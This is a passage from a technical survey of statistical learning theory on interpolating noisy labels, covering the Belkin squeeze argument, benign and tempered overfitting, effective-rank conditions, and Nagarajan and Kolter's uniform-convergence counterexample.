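The best classifiers of the time misclassified fewer than 0.3% of MNIST digits, so the Bayes risk with 10% noise is between 9.0% and 9.3%. The Gaussian interpolant's error was about three points higher, or a third more errors than the Bayes risk. But roughly two of those three points come from the limited number of training images and would remain without noise. Memorising the noise raised the Gaussian kernel's error on clean digits from 2.1% to 3.5%. The Laplacian kernel's error rose by only 0.3 points, small enough to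 be chance. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule's error rose far more, so fitting every label exactly is not harmless in general. Both kernel machines' errors were still falling as the training set grew. The Laplacian kernel's error with noise fell from 12.38% with 7,500 images to 11.41% with 15,000.

TIMIT is a different kind of test because its phonetic labels are already uncertain. Both kernels had an error of about 36.5% before noise was added, and the best speech systems of the time had errors above 30% on a version with 48 classes. The Bayes risk is unknown, so only the increase in error under added noise is informative. That increase was about what the formula gives for an optimal classifier.

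The noise level q went as high as 0.8. On MNIST, that makes 72% of the labels wrong, compared with 90% if all the labels were random. Belkin reports that the Laplacian kernel's error followed the Bayes risk very closely even at that noise level.

Later theory qualifies the word "optimal". According to *On the Multiple Descent of Minimum-Norm Interpolants* (2019), Rakhlin and Zhai proved in 2018 that the Laplacian interpolant does not converge to the best predictor when the number of input coordinates is fixed, whatever the kernel width. Pandit (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, calls such behaviour "tempered" overfitting, in which noise causes a lasting but limited excess risk, and lists Laplacian kernels among the examples. The experiments therefore support only the more modest claim that interpolating kernel machines came within a few points of the Bayes risk on these data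 sets, at sample sizes in the thousands or tens of thousands.

### The squeeze

In the 2021 survey, Belkin drew a short argument from these experiments. It concerns bounds of the form

R(f) − R̂(f) < O*( √(cap/n) ) for every f in the class,

where O* hides constants and logarithms. The capacity term cap may depend on the class alone or also on the training data.

Take two classes whose labels were clean before someone randomised a fraction q of them. No predictor has a risk below q/2. An interpolating predictor has an empirical risk of zero, so its generalisation gap equals its risk and is also at least q/2. A valid bound on the gap must therefore be at least q/2. Random guessing has a risk of 1/2, so a bound that is any use must be below 1/2. Together, these requirements give

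q/2 ≤ value of the bound < 1/2.

The upper end of this window is 1/q times the lower end. For q = 0.8, the bound must lie between 0.4 and 0.5, so it may overestimate the smallest possible gap by a factor of at most 1.25. With ten classes, both ends grow in the same proportion, to 0.72 and 0.90, so the factor is still 1.25.

Most bounds in learning theory have unspecified constants and logarithmic factors, which matter little in the classical setting. If the gap shrinks like 1/√n, a bound that is ten times too large becomes as good as an exact one once the learner has a hundred times as many examples. For an interpolating predictor on noisy data, the gap never falls below q/2, so more data cannot make up for a wrong constant, and the bound needs the right one.

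How severe this is depends on the noise level. With two classes and q = 0.1, the window runs from 0.05 to 0.5, a factor of 10. For the cat-and-dog task, where q = 0.2, the factor is 5. Few published bounds are tight to within a factor of 5 or 10, but such a bound is much easier to imagine than one tight to within a factor of 1.25. The experiments with 80% noise therefore matter much more to the argument than those with 10%.

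To show that interpolation is harmless, and not merely better than guessing, a bound must approach the Bayes risk, q/2, at every noise level. With q = 0.1, a bound of 0.3 beats guessing but still allows six times as many errors as necessary. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro made the corresponding point for linear regression in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* in 2020. The main term of their candidate bound would need a coefficient of exactly 1 in the limit, but the best general theorem of that type had a coefficient of 200,000 log³(n).

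The first, weaker requirement does not depend on whether kernel machines are truly optimal. If overfitting is tempered, the risk stays somewhat above q/2. As long as the risk is below 1/2, there is still a success to explain, and the window is no wider than before.

A bound can stay above q/2 as the training set grows and still be useful. In the classical setting, a good bound on the gap tends to zero. For an interpolating predictor, however, a bound on the gap is a bound on the risk, and no valid bound on the risk can fall below the Bayes risk. A bound of 0.13 for an interpolating cat-and-dog classifier would be excellent, because it would guarantee at least 87% agreement with new labels when no classifier can exceed 90%. Only a bound on the excess risk can be expected to tend to zero. To discredit a bound on the gap, one must show that its value is too large, and Belkin and colleagues tried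 to do this with a theorem for bounds that use the norm.

### Why fitting noise requires a large norm

The theorem concerns the Gaussian kernel with a fixed width, and extends to other very smooth kernels. The inputs lie in a bounded region of d-dimensional space, and the labels are noisy, so that the Bayes risk r is above zero. Then there are positive constants A and B such that, with high probability, every function h that fits all n training labels with some fixed margin t > 0 satisfies

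‖h‖ > A·exp( B·n^(1/d) ).

Fitting with margin t means that yᵢh(xᵢ) > t for every training example. Without this condition the theorem would be false, since dividing a function by a million preserves all its signs but makes its norm a million times smaller. An interpolant satisfies the condition for any t below 1, because yᵢh(xᵢ) = 1 on every example. The theorem holds whatever training algorithm produced h.

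The proof measures error with the hinge loss max(0, t − y·f(x)), which is zero exactly when the margin is at least t, so h has zero training loss. If an input has label 1 with probability p, a large positive f(x) gives a large loss when the label is −1, and a large negative f(x) gives one when the label is 1. The smallest expected loss on that input is 2t·min(p, 1 − p). Averaging over the inputs shows that every function has an expected loss of at least 2tr on new data, so the gap between h's training loss and its expected loss is at least 2tr.

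The next step asks how large a class must be to contain a function with such a gap. Let the ball of radius R be the set of all functions with RKHS norm below R. Its fat-shattering dimension V at scale γ is a version of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. It is the largest number of points at which one can fix reference levels such that functions in the ball realise every pattern of lying more than γ above or below them. By a classical theorem, with high probability every function in the ball has a training loss within

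C₁γ + C₂√(V/n)

of its expected loss, for some constants C₁ and C₂. If h belongs to the ball, this quantity must be at least 2tr. Choosing γ so that C₁γ = tr leaves C₂√(V/n) ≥ tr, and hence V ≥ (tr/C₂)²·n. A ball that contains a function fitting the noise therefore has a fat-shattering dimension proportional to the number of examples.

The last step turns this dimension into a lower bound on the norm. *Approximation beats concentration?* (Belkin, 2018) shows that functions in the Gaussian RKHS are so smooth that their values on a grid almost determine them everywhere. With m grid points, every function in the ball lies within C′R·exp(−C·m^(1/d)) of one fixed linear space of dimension m. The exponent 1/d appears because the spacing of a d-dimensional grid shrinks only like m^(−1/d). The approximation error drops below γ once m is of order log^d(R/γ), and a linear space of dimension m cannot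 shatter more than m + 1 points, so V is at most of order log^d(R/γ). Since V is also at least proportional to n, log(R/γ) is at least proportional to n^(1/d), which gives the theorem.

The second step is a two-sided uniform convergence argument. It assumes that training loss and expected loss are close throughout a ball of moderate size, and concludes that no function in the ball can fit the noise. The theorem therefore shows that interpolants of noisy data lie outside the balls for which uniform convergence gives a small gap between the two losses, which is not evidence that uniform convergence is false.

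Belkin and colleagues then applied the theorem to existing bounds. Most bounds for kernel methods add a penalty proportional to ‖f‖^α/n^β, for some powers α and β. One example is the r/√n penalty in Bartlett and colleagues' survey, where r is the norm. If the norm grows faster than any power of n, such a penalty tends to infinity. The bound then gets looser as data accumulate, while the measured test error improves.

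Belkin and colleagues knew of only two bounds that depend on the logarithm of the norm, and they set both aside because each contains an accuracy parameter that cannot be zero. One of these bounds, from Belkin, has a penalty of order log^(d/2)(nR)/√n for functions in a ball of radius R. If R is exp(B·n^(1/d)), its logarithm is B·n^(1/d), and raising this to the power d/2 gives a constant times √n. This cancels the √n in the denominator, so the penalty tends to a constant. As in the squeeze, the question is whether that constant is below 0.5, and Belkin did not work out the constants.

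### How much the theorem contributes

The exponent in the theorem's lower limit on the norm grows very slowly when the number of input coordinates, d, is large. In the synthetic experiments d was 50, so n^(1/d) rises only from 1.15 to 1.32 between a thousand and a million training points. If B were 1, the lower limit would increase by less than a fifth over that range. If A were also 1, the limit would not exceed √n until n reached about 10^104. MNIST images have 784 coordinates, which makes the growth slower still, although Belkin notes that the effective dimension of real data can be much lower than the number of coordinates. The values of A and B are unknown, so the theorem does not show that any particular bound is vacuous at realistic sample sizes.

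An older and cruder result is more informative in high dimensions. It bounds the fat-shattering dimension of the ball by a constant times R²/γ², for a broad class of kernels and any number of coordinates. Combined with the second step of the proof, it implies that the norm must grow at least in proportion to √n. A penalty proportional to the norm divided by √n then cannot shrink to zero, but it need not diverge, so a useful bound is still possible.

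The theorem also leaves out the Laplacian kernel, which is not smooth, so the exponential lower bound applies only to the Gaussian. In the experiments with noisy MNIST labels, the Laplacian interpolant came closest to the Bayes risk. The squeeze argument applies to both kernels.

The argument therefore depends largely on the norms that Belkin and colleagues measured. On the first synthetic set, adding 1% noise raised the norm, and any penalty proportional to it, more than tenfold, while the Bayes risk rose by at most one percentage point. The norm also grew quickly with the number of training points. On MNIST, too, 1% noise increased the norm considerably. On the second synthetic set and on TIMIT, which are noisy from the start, additional noise hardly changed the norm, although it raised the test error as usual. The equations behind the interpolants are numerically unstable, so the reported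 norms may be too small, which would understate the evidence for the argument.

Long training times are further, indirect evidence of large norms. Each step of gradient descent can increase the norm of a kernel machine only by a limited amount, so reaching a predictor with a very large norm takes many steps. With the Gaussian kernel, fitting MNIST took 20 passes through the data with the original labels and 873 with random labels. SVHN took 46 and 1,066, and TIMIT, whose labels were already noisy, took 7 and 22. With the Laplacian kernel, MNIST took 4 and 7 passes, SVHN 8 and 21, and TIMIT 3 and 4, much like the ReLU networks of Zhang and colleagues. The two kernels have similar test errors despite differing enormously in how easily they fit noise. Belkin and colleagues inferred that good prediction comes from the form of the kernel and has little to do with how training proceeds.

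The measurements show that the norm predicts the risk poorly, and early readers took this as the main lesson. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (2019) describes the 2018 result as showing that the minimum norm cannot explain the good performance of these interpolants. This is somewhat too strong, because the experiments compared norms and errors, and the theorem rules out only penalties that increase as a power of the norm once n is large enough. Neither excludes a formula that combines the norm with other properties of the training inputs. Belkin and colleagues remark in a footnote that the norm of the interpolant also tends to infinity for clean labels if they jump from −1 to 1 at a boundary, since no function in a smooth RKHS can jump. Their theorem does not determine how fast the norm grows in that case.

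### Failing bounds and impossible bounds

Readers have taken three claims from this work, some better supported than others. The most modest is that the bounds known in 2018 did not explain the performance of interpolating kernel machines on noisy data. Belkin and colleagues made a good case for this. The known bounds had large or unspecified constants, and most of the bounds increased with a power of the norm, which was large in their measurements. They therefore called for a theory of kernel methods that does not rely on norm-based bounds. The only interpolating method they knew to have a guarantee for noisy labels was the 1-nearest-neighbour rule.

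A stronger claim is that any successful bound of the usual form would need nearly exact constants. This follows from the squeeze when the noise is heavy, and at every noise level if the bound must show that the risk is close to the Bayes risk. Belkin made this point in the 2021 survey and added that no general bounds of that kind are known.

The strongest claim is that no such bound can exist, and its wording changed over time. In 2018, Belkin and colleagues wrote that it would be difficult to reconcile their results with the usual norm-based bounds. Zhou and colleagues quote Belkin as saying in a July 2019 talk that there are no uniform bounds with sufficiently tight constants, "and no reason they should exist." In the 2021 survey, Belkin wrote that the 2018 experiments had made explanations by data-dependent bounds "implausible, if not outright impossible". He argued that the capacity term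 would have to "magically" reflect the noise level, and concluded that good performance on noisy data is incompatible with bounds used to infer the risk from the empirical risk, "independently of the nature of the capacity term".

By 2021 Belkin could also cite two impossibility theorems, one by Nagarajan and Kolter and one by Bartlett and Long, and the confident wording draws on both. The noisy-label argument alone does not support that wording, because it determines the range in which a bound must lie but does not show that no formula can give a bound in that range.

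The remark about magic is correct for class-only bounds. As in the random-label experiments, such a bound has the same value whether 10% or 80% of the labels are random. It must therefore be at least 0.4 in both cases, although the risk may be close to 0.05 when only 10% are random.

A data-dependent bound, by contrast, can reflect the noise level, because the training labels contain information about it. If near-identical photos in the training set often have opposite labels, the noise level must be high. The norm of the interpolant also increases with such conflicts. In the linear model that Zhou and colleagues studied, the squared norm converges to the noise variance after suitable scaling.

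Belkin acknowledged part of this in a footnote to the survey, limiting the objection to the usual capacity measures, such as norms and covering numbers. He noted that one could "cheat" by letting the capacity term depend on complicated operations on the data, such as cross-validation, but left open whether this would give a useful generalisation bound. With that exception, the conclusion no longer covers every possible capacity term. It becomes a conjecture about familiar ones, and settling it requires specifying exactly what the formula may use.

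## From 2018: when fitting noise is provably harmless

The dispute over what a formula may use assumes that interpolating noisy labels can bring the risk close to the Bayes risk. In 2018 the evidence for this was mostly experimental. Proofs appeared within two years, first for rules that average nearby labels and then for linear regression. Other proofs from the same period set limits, some of which apply to the kernels that Belkin, Ma and Mandal had tested.

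### Rules that rely on nearby labels

The oldest guarantee, proved by Thomas Cover and Peter Hart in 1967, is that the risk of the 1-nearest-neighbour rule tends to at most twice the Bayes risk, R*, as the training set grows. With enough photos, the nearest training photo is almost identical to the new one, so their labels are in effect independent draws from the same distribution. The rule errs when the two labels differ. If a photo's label is "dog" with probability η, this happens with probability 2η(1 − η). *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018) points out that the average over all photos is at most 2R*(1 − R*).

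For the cat-and-dog task the limit is 2 · 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.18. Given the rule's error of 4.6% on clean MNIST labels, the same reasoning with ten classes predicts an error of about 20.8% with 10% noise. The error measured in the 2018 experiments was 21.2%. With two classes, an interpolating predictor can therefore beat guessing at any noise level below 50%, although with 40% of the labels wrong the limit is 0.48, barely below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

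Belkin, Hsu and Mitra analysed simplicial interpolation, a rule that does much better. It divides the region between the training inputs into simplices (triangles in the plane, tetrahedra in space) whose corners are training inputs. Inside a simplex, the prediction is a weighted average of the d + 1 corner labels. The weights vary linearly and add up to 1, and each corner has weight 1 at its own position, so the rule fits every training label exactly.

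Suppose that the correct label is "cat" (0) throughout a simplex, but one corner is mislabelled "dog" (1). The interpolated value at any point is then the weight of the mislabelled corner, and the rule predicts "dog" only where that weight exceeds 1/2. This region is a half-scale copy of the simplex at the mislabelled corner, so it takes up 2^(−d) of the volume. The nearest-neighbour rule predicts "dog" wherever the mislabelled corner is closest, which in a regular simplex is 1/(d + 1) of the volume.

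With more coordinates, a simplex has more corners, and several may have wrong labels. The risks in the table add up all these cases for 10% label noise, in the limit of many examples and away from the boundary between the classes.

| Coordinates | Share spoiled by one wrong corner, simplicial | Same share, nearest neighbour | Limiting risk, simplicial | Limiting risk, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
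| 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0.166 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/11 | 0.108 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 1/21 | 0.101 | 0.18 |

If η stays a fixed distance from 1/2, the limiting excess risk shrinks exponentially with the number of coordinates, d. In regression it shrinks more slowly. A weighted average of labels with noise variance σ² has variance σ² times the sum of the squared weights, and this sum averages 2/(d + 2) over a simplex. When d = 10, the rule's limiting excess risk is therefore at most a sixth of the noise variance.

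Both rules keep some excess risk in any fixed dimension. Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov (2018), in *Does data interpolation contradict statistical optimality?*, eliminated it with weights that become infinite at the training inputs. Their prediction is

f(x) = Σ yᵢK((x − xᵢ)/h) / Σ K((x − xᵢ)/h), where K(u) = ‖u‖^(−a) for ‖u‖ ≤ 1 and K(u) = 0 otherwise.

Very close to a training input, that input's label outweighs all the others, so the rule interpolates. Elsewhere it averages the labels within distance h, like an ordinary smoothing method.

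The error has two parts. Suppose the true function changes by at most L·r^β over a distance r, with β at most 1. Using labels up to a distance h away then adds at most L²h^(2β) to the error. The noise adds at most a constant times σ²/(nh^d), since about nh^d labels lie within reach and their errors largely cancel. The noise bound requires the integral of K² to be finite, which holds when a < d/2. The spikes at the training inputs may be infinitely high if they are thin enough.

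Setting h = n^(−1/(2β+d)) balances the two sources of error and gives an excess risk of at most a constant times n^(−2β/(2β+d)). No method, interpolating or not, has a better worst-case rate for functions of this smoothness, so interpolation is harmless here in a strong sense. The rate is still slow when there are many coordinates. With β = 1 and ten coordinates, halving the excess risk takes 64 times as many examples.

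"Harmless" here means harmless on average over new inputs. Belkin, Hsu and Mitra proved that, as the training set grows, the inputs such a classifier gets wrong come arbitrarily close to every input, even though their total probability tends to zero. They suggest that this may explain adversarial examples, which are inputs that a network misclassifies after a tiny change.

These proofs all calculate the risk directly, from the distances between inputs and the way label errors average out, rather than bounding the generalisation gap.

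### The price of interpolation in linear regression

The kernel machines of 2018 were minimum-norm interpolants, which do not simply average nearby labels. For the linear version, Muthukumar and colleagues first asked how well any interpolant could do. In *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* they considered an ideal interpolant, whose designer knows the true weights w* and may pick any w that fits the training data. If the vector e contains the n label errors, an exact fit means X(w − w*) = e. The excess risk is the squared length of w − w*, measured in coordinates in which the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1. Minimising it is another minimum-norm problem, and the smallest possible value is

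eᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹e,

where B is the matrix of training inputs after the features have been rescaled in this way.

With many more Gaussian features than examples, BBᵀ is close to d times the identity matrix and e has squared length close to nσ², so the excess risk is about σ²n/d. Its exact average is σ²n/(d − n − 1). For 10,000 examples and a million features, this is about 1% of the noise variance. For 20,000 features it is about 100%, which makes the total risk about twice the Bayes risk. With Gaussian features, interpolation can be harmless only if the ratio of features to examples grows without limit.

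Computing the ideal interpolant requires knowing w*, so it is not a learning method. The minimum-norm interpolant does not require w*, but it can lose the signal. If all features are independent with equal variance, it keeps only the part of w* in the span of the training inputs, which on average accounts for n/d of the squared length of w*. With a million features and 10,000 examples, the noise does almost no harm, but 99% of the signal is missing.

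### Effective ranks

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, determined which covariances allow the minimum-norm interpolant both to retain the signal and to hide the noise. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances of the inputs along a set of uncorrelated directions. Two effective ranks describe the directions after the first k:

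rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …) / λₖ₊₁ and Rₖ = (λₖ₊₁ + λₖ₊₂ + …)² / (λₖ₊₁² + λₖ₊₂² + …).

Both ranks equal the number of remaining directions if those directions all have the same variance, and both are smaller if a few directions dominate. In general Rₖ lies between rₖ and rₖ².

The theorem assumes that, after scaling, the components of an input along these directions are independent and have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ ≥ bn, where b is a constant greater than 1. If k* is below a certain fraction of n, then with probability at least 1 − δ the excess risk is at most

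c‖w*‖²λ₁ · max( √(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(ln(1/δ)/n) ) + c·ln(1/δ)·σ² · ( k*/n + n/R_k* ),

where c is another constant. The first term is the loss of signal and the second is the harm from the noise. The second term is correct up to constants, because Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the expected excess risk is at least σ²/c times the same sum. If k* is above the permitted fraction of n, the expected excess risk is at least σ²/c.

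Weak directions absorb noise through their contribution to XXᵀ, the matrix of inner products between training inputs. When there are many weak directions, their contributions to the inner product of two different inputs nearly cancel, while their contributions to the inner product of an input with itself add up to about S, the total variance of the directions after k*. They therefore add roughly S times the identity matrix to XXᵀ. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights instead of interpolating, adds a multiple of the identity in the same place. So the interpolant treats the strong directions much as ridge regression would, and uses the weak ones to fit what is left over.

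A label error eᵢ adds about eᵢxᵢ/S to the weights in the weak directions. At the training input xᵢ, this changes the prediction by about eᵢ, because the weak part of xᵢ has squared length S. At a new input, the change is eᵢ/S times the inner product of two unrelated weak parts, and its typical size is eᵢ/√R_k*. The n label errors are independent, so the squares of these changes add up to about σ²n/R_k*. The strong directions add σ²k*/n, the usual error from estimating k* weights from n noisy labels.

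With 10,000 examples, one covariance where this works has ten directions with variance 1 and a million with variance 0.0001. The ranks r₀ to r₉ are between 101 and 110, well below n, while r₁₀ and R₁₀ are both a million. So k* is 10 if b is below 100, and the noise sum is 10/10,000 + 10,000/1,000,000 = 0.011. The weak directions act like a ridge penalty of 100. This shrinks the weights of the strong directions by only about 1%, because the data in each strong direction have a total squared size of about 10,000. If the number of weak directions grows like n^1.5 and their total variance like √n, every term of the bound tends to zero.

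Let λᵢ = 1/i² for infinitely many directions. Then rₖ is only slightly larger than k, so it does not reach bn until k is about bn, far above the permitted fraction of n. The expected excess risk therefore stays above σ²/c, however many examples there are. Although there are infinitely many weak directions, at every scale too few of them have similar variances for the noise to be spread among them.

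Overfitting is rarely benign when the eigenvalues form a fixed infinite sequence. Among sequences of the form i^(−α)·ln^(−β)(i + 1), only those with α = 1 and β > 1 are benign, and even then convergence is very slow. With β = 2, k*/n shrinks like 1/ln n, which falls only from 0.11 to 0.07 between 10,000 and a million examples. *Benign Overfitting Property of the Minimum ℓ_q-norm Interpolant Estimator in Regression Problem* (2026) also obtains a logarithmic rate in this setting. Bartlett and colleagues regard a finite number of dimensions that grows faster than n as the more typical setting for benign overfitting.

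The signal condition, that r₀ be small compared with n, is a separate requirement and can fail even when labels are clean. *The Fourth Quadrant* (Ranade and Sahai, 2026) gives an example with one informative direction of variance 100 and 50,000 uninformative directions of variance 1. Here r₀ is about 501, so the condition fails with 500 examples. The interpolant then gives the informative direction only half its correct weight, and its error is a quarter of the error from always predicting zero. The best linear combination of the training inputs achieves the same error with about 15 examples, but it does not fit their labels.

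### What a sample reveals about the covariance

The theorem gives a distribution-dependent bound. Evaluating it requires the true eigenvalues, the noise variance, the length of w* and the constants b and c, which the proof leaves unspecified.

The eigenvalues of the sample covariance cannot replace the true ones. A sample of n inputs spans at most n directions, so its covariance matrix has an effective rank of at most n, and the estimate of n/R_k* is always at least 1. In the example above, the true covariance has a million weak directions with variance 0.0001. The sample covariance has about 10,000 with variance near 0.01, a hundred times too large, and zero variance in all other directions. This distortion is large when there are far more weak directions than examples, which benign overfitting requires.

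The effective ranks can be estimated from the inputs, however. Once the strong directions are removed, the average squared length of the inputs estimates the sum of the remaining variances, and the average squared inner product of two different inputs estimates the sum of the squares of those variances. In the example these averages are about 100 and 0.01, which gives the correct R₁₀ of 100²/0.01 = 1,000,000. A sample of 10,000 inputs contains about 50 million pairs to average over.

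A data-dependent bound could in principle use such estimates, but it would hold only for distributions that satisfy the theorem's assumptions. A model-dependent bound cannot use them, and this restriction is central to Bartlett and Long's impossibility proof.

### Kernels in a fixed number of dimensions

A kernel machine is also a minimum-norm linear interpolant, but its features are all functions of the same few input coordinates, so they are not independent. *Harmless interpolation in regression and classification with structured features* (2021) reported that proofs of harmless interpolation still needed either strong assumptions about the features or inputs with many coordinates.

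Rakhlin and Zhai (2018) proved in *Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* that the second condition is necessary for the Laplacian kernel, at least when the number of coordinates is odd. Their result covers all kernel widths at once, so choosing the width after seeing the data does not help.

The proof compares the kernel's width with the typical distance between neighbouring training inputs, which is of order n^(−1/d). If the kernel is at least about that wide, the interpolant is too smooth to return quickly to the correct value after fitting a wrong label. It stays wrong in a region with volume of order 1/n, and n such regions cover a fixed share of the space. If the kernel is much narrower, the interpolant falls towards zero between the training inputs and loses the signal. The singular weights of Belkin, Rakhlin and Tsybakov avoid both problems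 because they combine thin spikes with a broad average.

The lasting excess risk need not be large, however. The tempered methods of Pandit and colleagues lie between benign methods, whose risk tends to the Bayes risk, and catastrophic methods, whose risk tends to infinity in regression and to the level of guessing in classification. The 1-nearest-neighbour rule is tempered, and singular-kernel averaging is benign.

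For kernels whose eigenvalues decay like i^(−α), Pandit and colleagues calculated that the interpolant's excess risk tends to (α − 1)σ². For the Laplacian kernel, α is 1 + 1/d, so the limit is σ²/d. They classify the Gaussian kernel, whose eigenvalues fall faster than any power, as catastrophic.

Their calculation treats the kernel's features as Gaussian, so the constant is only approximate. In one dimension, the formula gives an excess risk of σ², but the actual value is 2σ²/3, because the Laplacian interpolant of dense data is nearly a set of straight lines between neighbouring points, as in simplicial interpolation.

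Deep networks can be tempered too. When Pandit and colleagues trained a wide residual network to interpolate CIFAR10 images of animals and vehicles with some labels flipped, the test error rose with the noise, and this effect persisted as the training set grew.

Li, Zhang and Lin (2023), in *Kernel interpolation generalizes poorly*, proved a lower bound without the Gaussian approximation. It applies to a wide range of kernels with power-law eigenvalues, including the kernel that describes very wide ReLU networks on a sphere. The proof starts from the fact that removing the ridge penalty can only increase the harm from noise. With a ridge penalty λ, that harm is about σ²λ^(−1/α)/n. They showed that this estimate holds until λ is almost as small as n^(−α), where the harm is nearly constant in n.

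As a result, for any ε > 0, the excess risk exceeds a constant times σ²n^(−ε) once n is large enough. If it shrinks at all, it shrinks more slowly than any negative power of n. Li and colleagues note that this does not quite rule out convergence to the Bayes risk, because the required n depends on ε.

Two papers from 2026 address how far these results depend on the exact norm. In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues studied norms that measure the size of a function's first k derivatives by averaging their p-th powers. For k between d/p and 1.5d/p, they proved that the excess risk stays above a positive constant for every interpolant whose norm is within a fixed factor of the minimum. Fitting noise therefore remains harmful even when the training procedure only roughly minimises such a norm.

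Barzilai and Shamir (2026), in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions*, return to linear regression with many features, where the results are more favourable. They replace the usual squared length of the weight vector with the sum of the p-th powers of its entries. For every p > 1, they prove benign overfitting under conditions similar to those of Bartlett and colleagues, without requiring Gaussian inputs. For p = 2, the conditions require the total variance of the weak directions to be far below n and their number to be far above n, as in the example with a million weak directions.

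For p = 1, earlier papers had proved benign overfitting for Gaussian inputs, but it can fail when the input coordinates are scaled random signs. The excess risk can then grow at least like σ²·ln n. A bound based on the covariance alone would therefore not be enough to tell whether overfitting is benign for this norm.

### The near-optimal curves of 2018

These limits are compatible with the 2018 measurements for the Laplacian kernel. Suppose the data have 20 effective coordinates and the labels are −1 and 1, with one in ten wrong. The noise variance is then 0.36, so the formula σ²/d gives an excess risk of 0.018 in squared error. The predictions therefore fluctuate with a standard deviation of 0.13 around the correct average, which is 0.8 or −0.8. Such fluctuations would almost never change the sign, so the classifier would look optimal even though its overfitting is tempered.

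With 40% of the labels wrong, the average is 0.2 or −0.2 and the standard deviation rises to 0.22. If the fluctuations are roughly normal, they change the prediction about 18% of the time and raise the risk from 0.40 to 0.44. Heavy noise is therefore a much better test of whether a curve is near-optimal, and it also leaves the narrowest range for a bound that is both correct and nontrivial.

The Gaussian kernel is harder to explain, since its interpolants are catastrophic as the sample grows but did well in the experiments. The number of coordinates probably explains much of this. With 50 coordinates, as in the synthetic data, there are 1,275 different products of two coordinates and 22,100 products of three. For a smooth kernel on such data, the products of three can supply enough weak directions of similar strength to absorb the noise in a few thousand labels. This is only an analogy with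 the linear theorem, because these products are not independent.

Results for kernels whose input dimension d grows with the sample size n support this explanation. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (2024) reports that when n grows like d^γ, interpolation can achieve the best possible rate, converge more slowly or fail to converge, depending on γ and the smoothness of the true function. Interpolation fails when γ is a whole number. A good result at one sample size therefore does not guarantee one at a much larger size with the same input dimension.

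Theory also suggests why the interpolants could match early stopping even on greyscale CIFAR10, which the kernels learned poorly. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) analyses the ratio of the interpolant's risk to that of the best-tuned ridge predictor. If Rₖ is large compared with n for some small k, this ratio is close to 1, even when neither predictor can learn the target.

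The stronger form of the squeeze requires a bound to approach the Bayes risk, which is fair only where the interpolant's own risk does so. Theory suggests that it does not for the Laplacian and Gaussian kernels with a fixed number of coordinates, regardless of how the curves looked at 15,000 examples. Convergence to the Bayes risk has been proved for singular-kernel averages and for minimum-norm linear regression with a benign covariance, so a bound can be held to that standard in those cases.

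## 2019: a case where uniform convergence fails

These proofs of harmless interpolation did not use uniform convergence. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued that uniform convergence cannot give a useful bound for some learning problems. They described a simple classifier with almost no risk for which every two-sided uniform bound is close to 1, even if the bound covers only the predictors that the algorithm is likely to return.

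### Bounds that grow with the training set

Nagarajan and Kolter's argument starts from measurements on MNIST. They trained fully connected ReLU networks of depth 5, with 1,024 units per layer, on between 128 and 32,768 images. They used stochastic gradient descent on one image at a time and stopped once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. The test error scaled as n^(−0.43), where n is the number of training images, and so fell about elevenfold over that range.

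They then evaluated two margin bounds on these networks, the spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky and the similar PAC-Bayes bound of Neyshabur and colleagues. Both bounds divide a product of spectral norms by √n, so they shrink with more data only if the norms grow slowly. The product grew roughly in proportion to n, and the distance of the weights from their random starting values grew at least as fast as n^0.4. Both bounds therefore rose at least as fast as n^0.68, an increase of more than fortyfold over the range. Before constants and logarithms, they were around 10,000 or more throughout, far above 1. By contrast, a crude bound based on the number of weights falls like 1/√n.

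Two obvious changes to the bounds did not help. The first was to measure distances from the centre of the region that training explores instead of from the initial weights. But the distance between the weights learned from two independent training sets also grew with n, so that region widens too. The second was to use a larger margin. Even with the median margin, which counts half of the training images as errors, the bounds still rose like n^0.48.

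The growth rate depends heavily on how training proceeds.

| Network and training | Test error | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 units per layer, one image per step | n^(−0.43) | n^0.68 |
| 1,024 units per layer, 32 images per step | n^(−0.44) | n^(−0.23) |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | n^(−0.35) | n^(−0.07) at best |

With 16,384 training images, larger batches lowered the bounds by a factor of about 100, although the test error rose slightly. The norms in these bounds evidently depend on something in training that has little effect on the risk. In 2018 Belkin and colleagues had also seen norms grow with sample size, but label noise could account for that growth, whereas MNIST labels are nearly clean.

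These measurements discredit particular formulas in particular settings. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed an example they could analyse exactly to find out whether the fault lay in uniform convergence itself.

### A classifier trained in one step

Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates, which are irrelevant to the label, with D much larger than n. The label y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part of the input is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part is Gaussian with variance 32/D in each coordinate, so its squared length is close to 32. The labels contain no errors, and the Bayes risk is zero.

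The predictor is the sign of w·x. The weights start at zero, and the algorithm takes one gradient step that increases y(w·x) on every training example. This step adds yᵢxᵢ to the weights for each example i. The signal parts all point in the same direction, so the signal weights are 2nu. The noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

On any input, the signal weights contribute 2nu·2u = 4 to y(w·x), since u has squared length 1/n. On a training input, the noise weights contribute another 32, because they include that input's own noise vector. The noise vectors of the other examples are nearly orthogonal to that vector, and together they add a random term of typical size 32√(n/D). The table gives the values of y(w·x) for 10,000 examples and 10 million noise coordinates.

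| Input | Signal | Its own noise vector | Other noise vectors | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training input | 4 | 32 | about ±1 | right |
| New input | 4 | none | about ±1 | almost always right |
| Training input with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | about ±1 | wrong |

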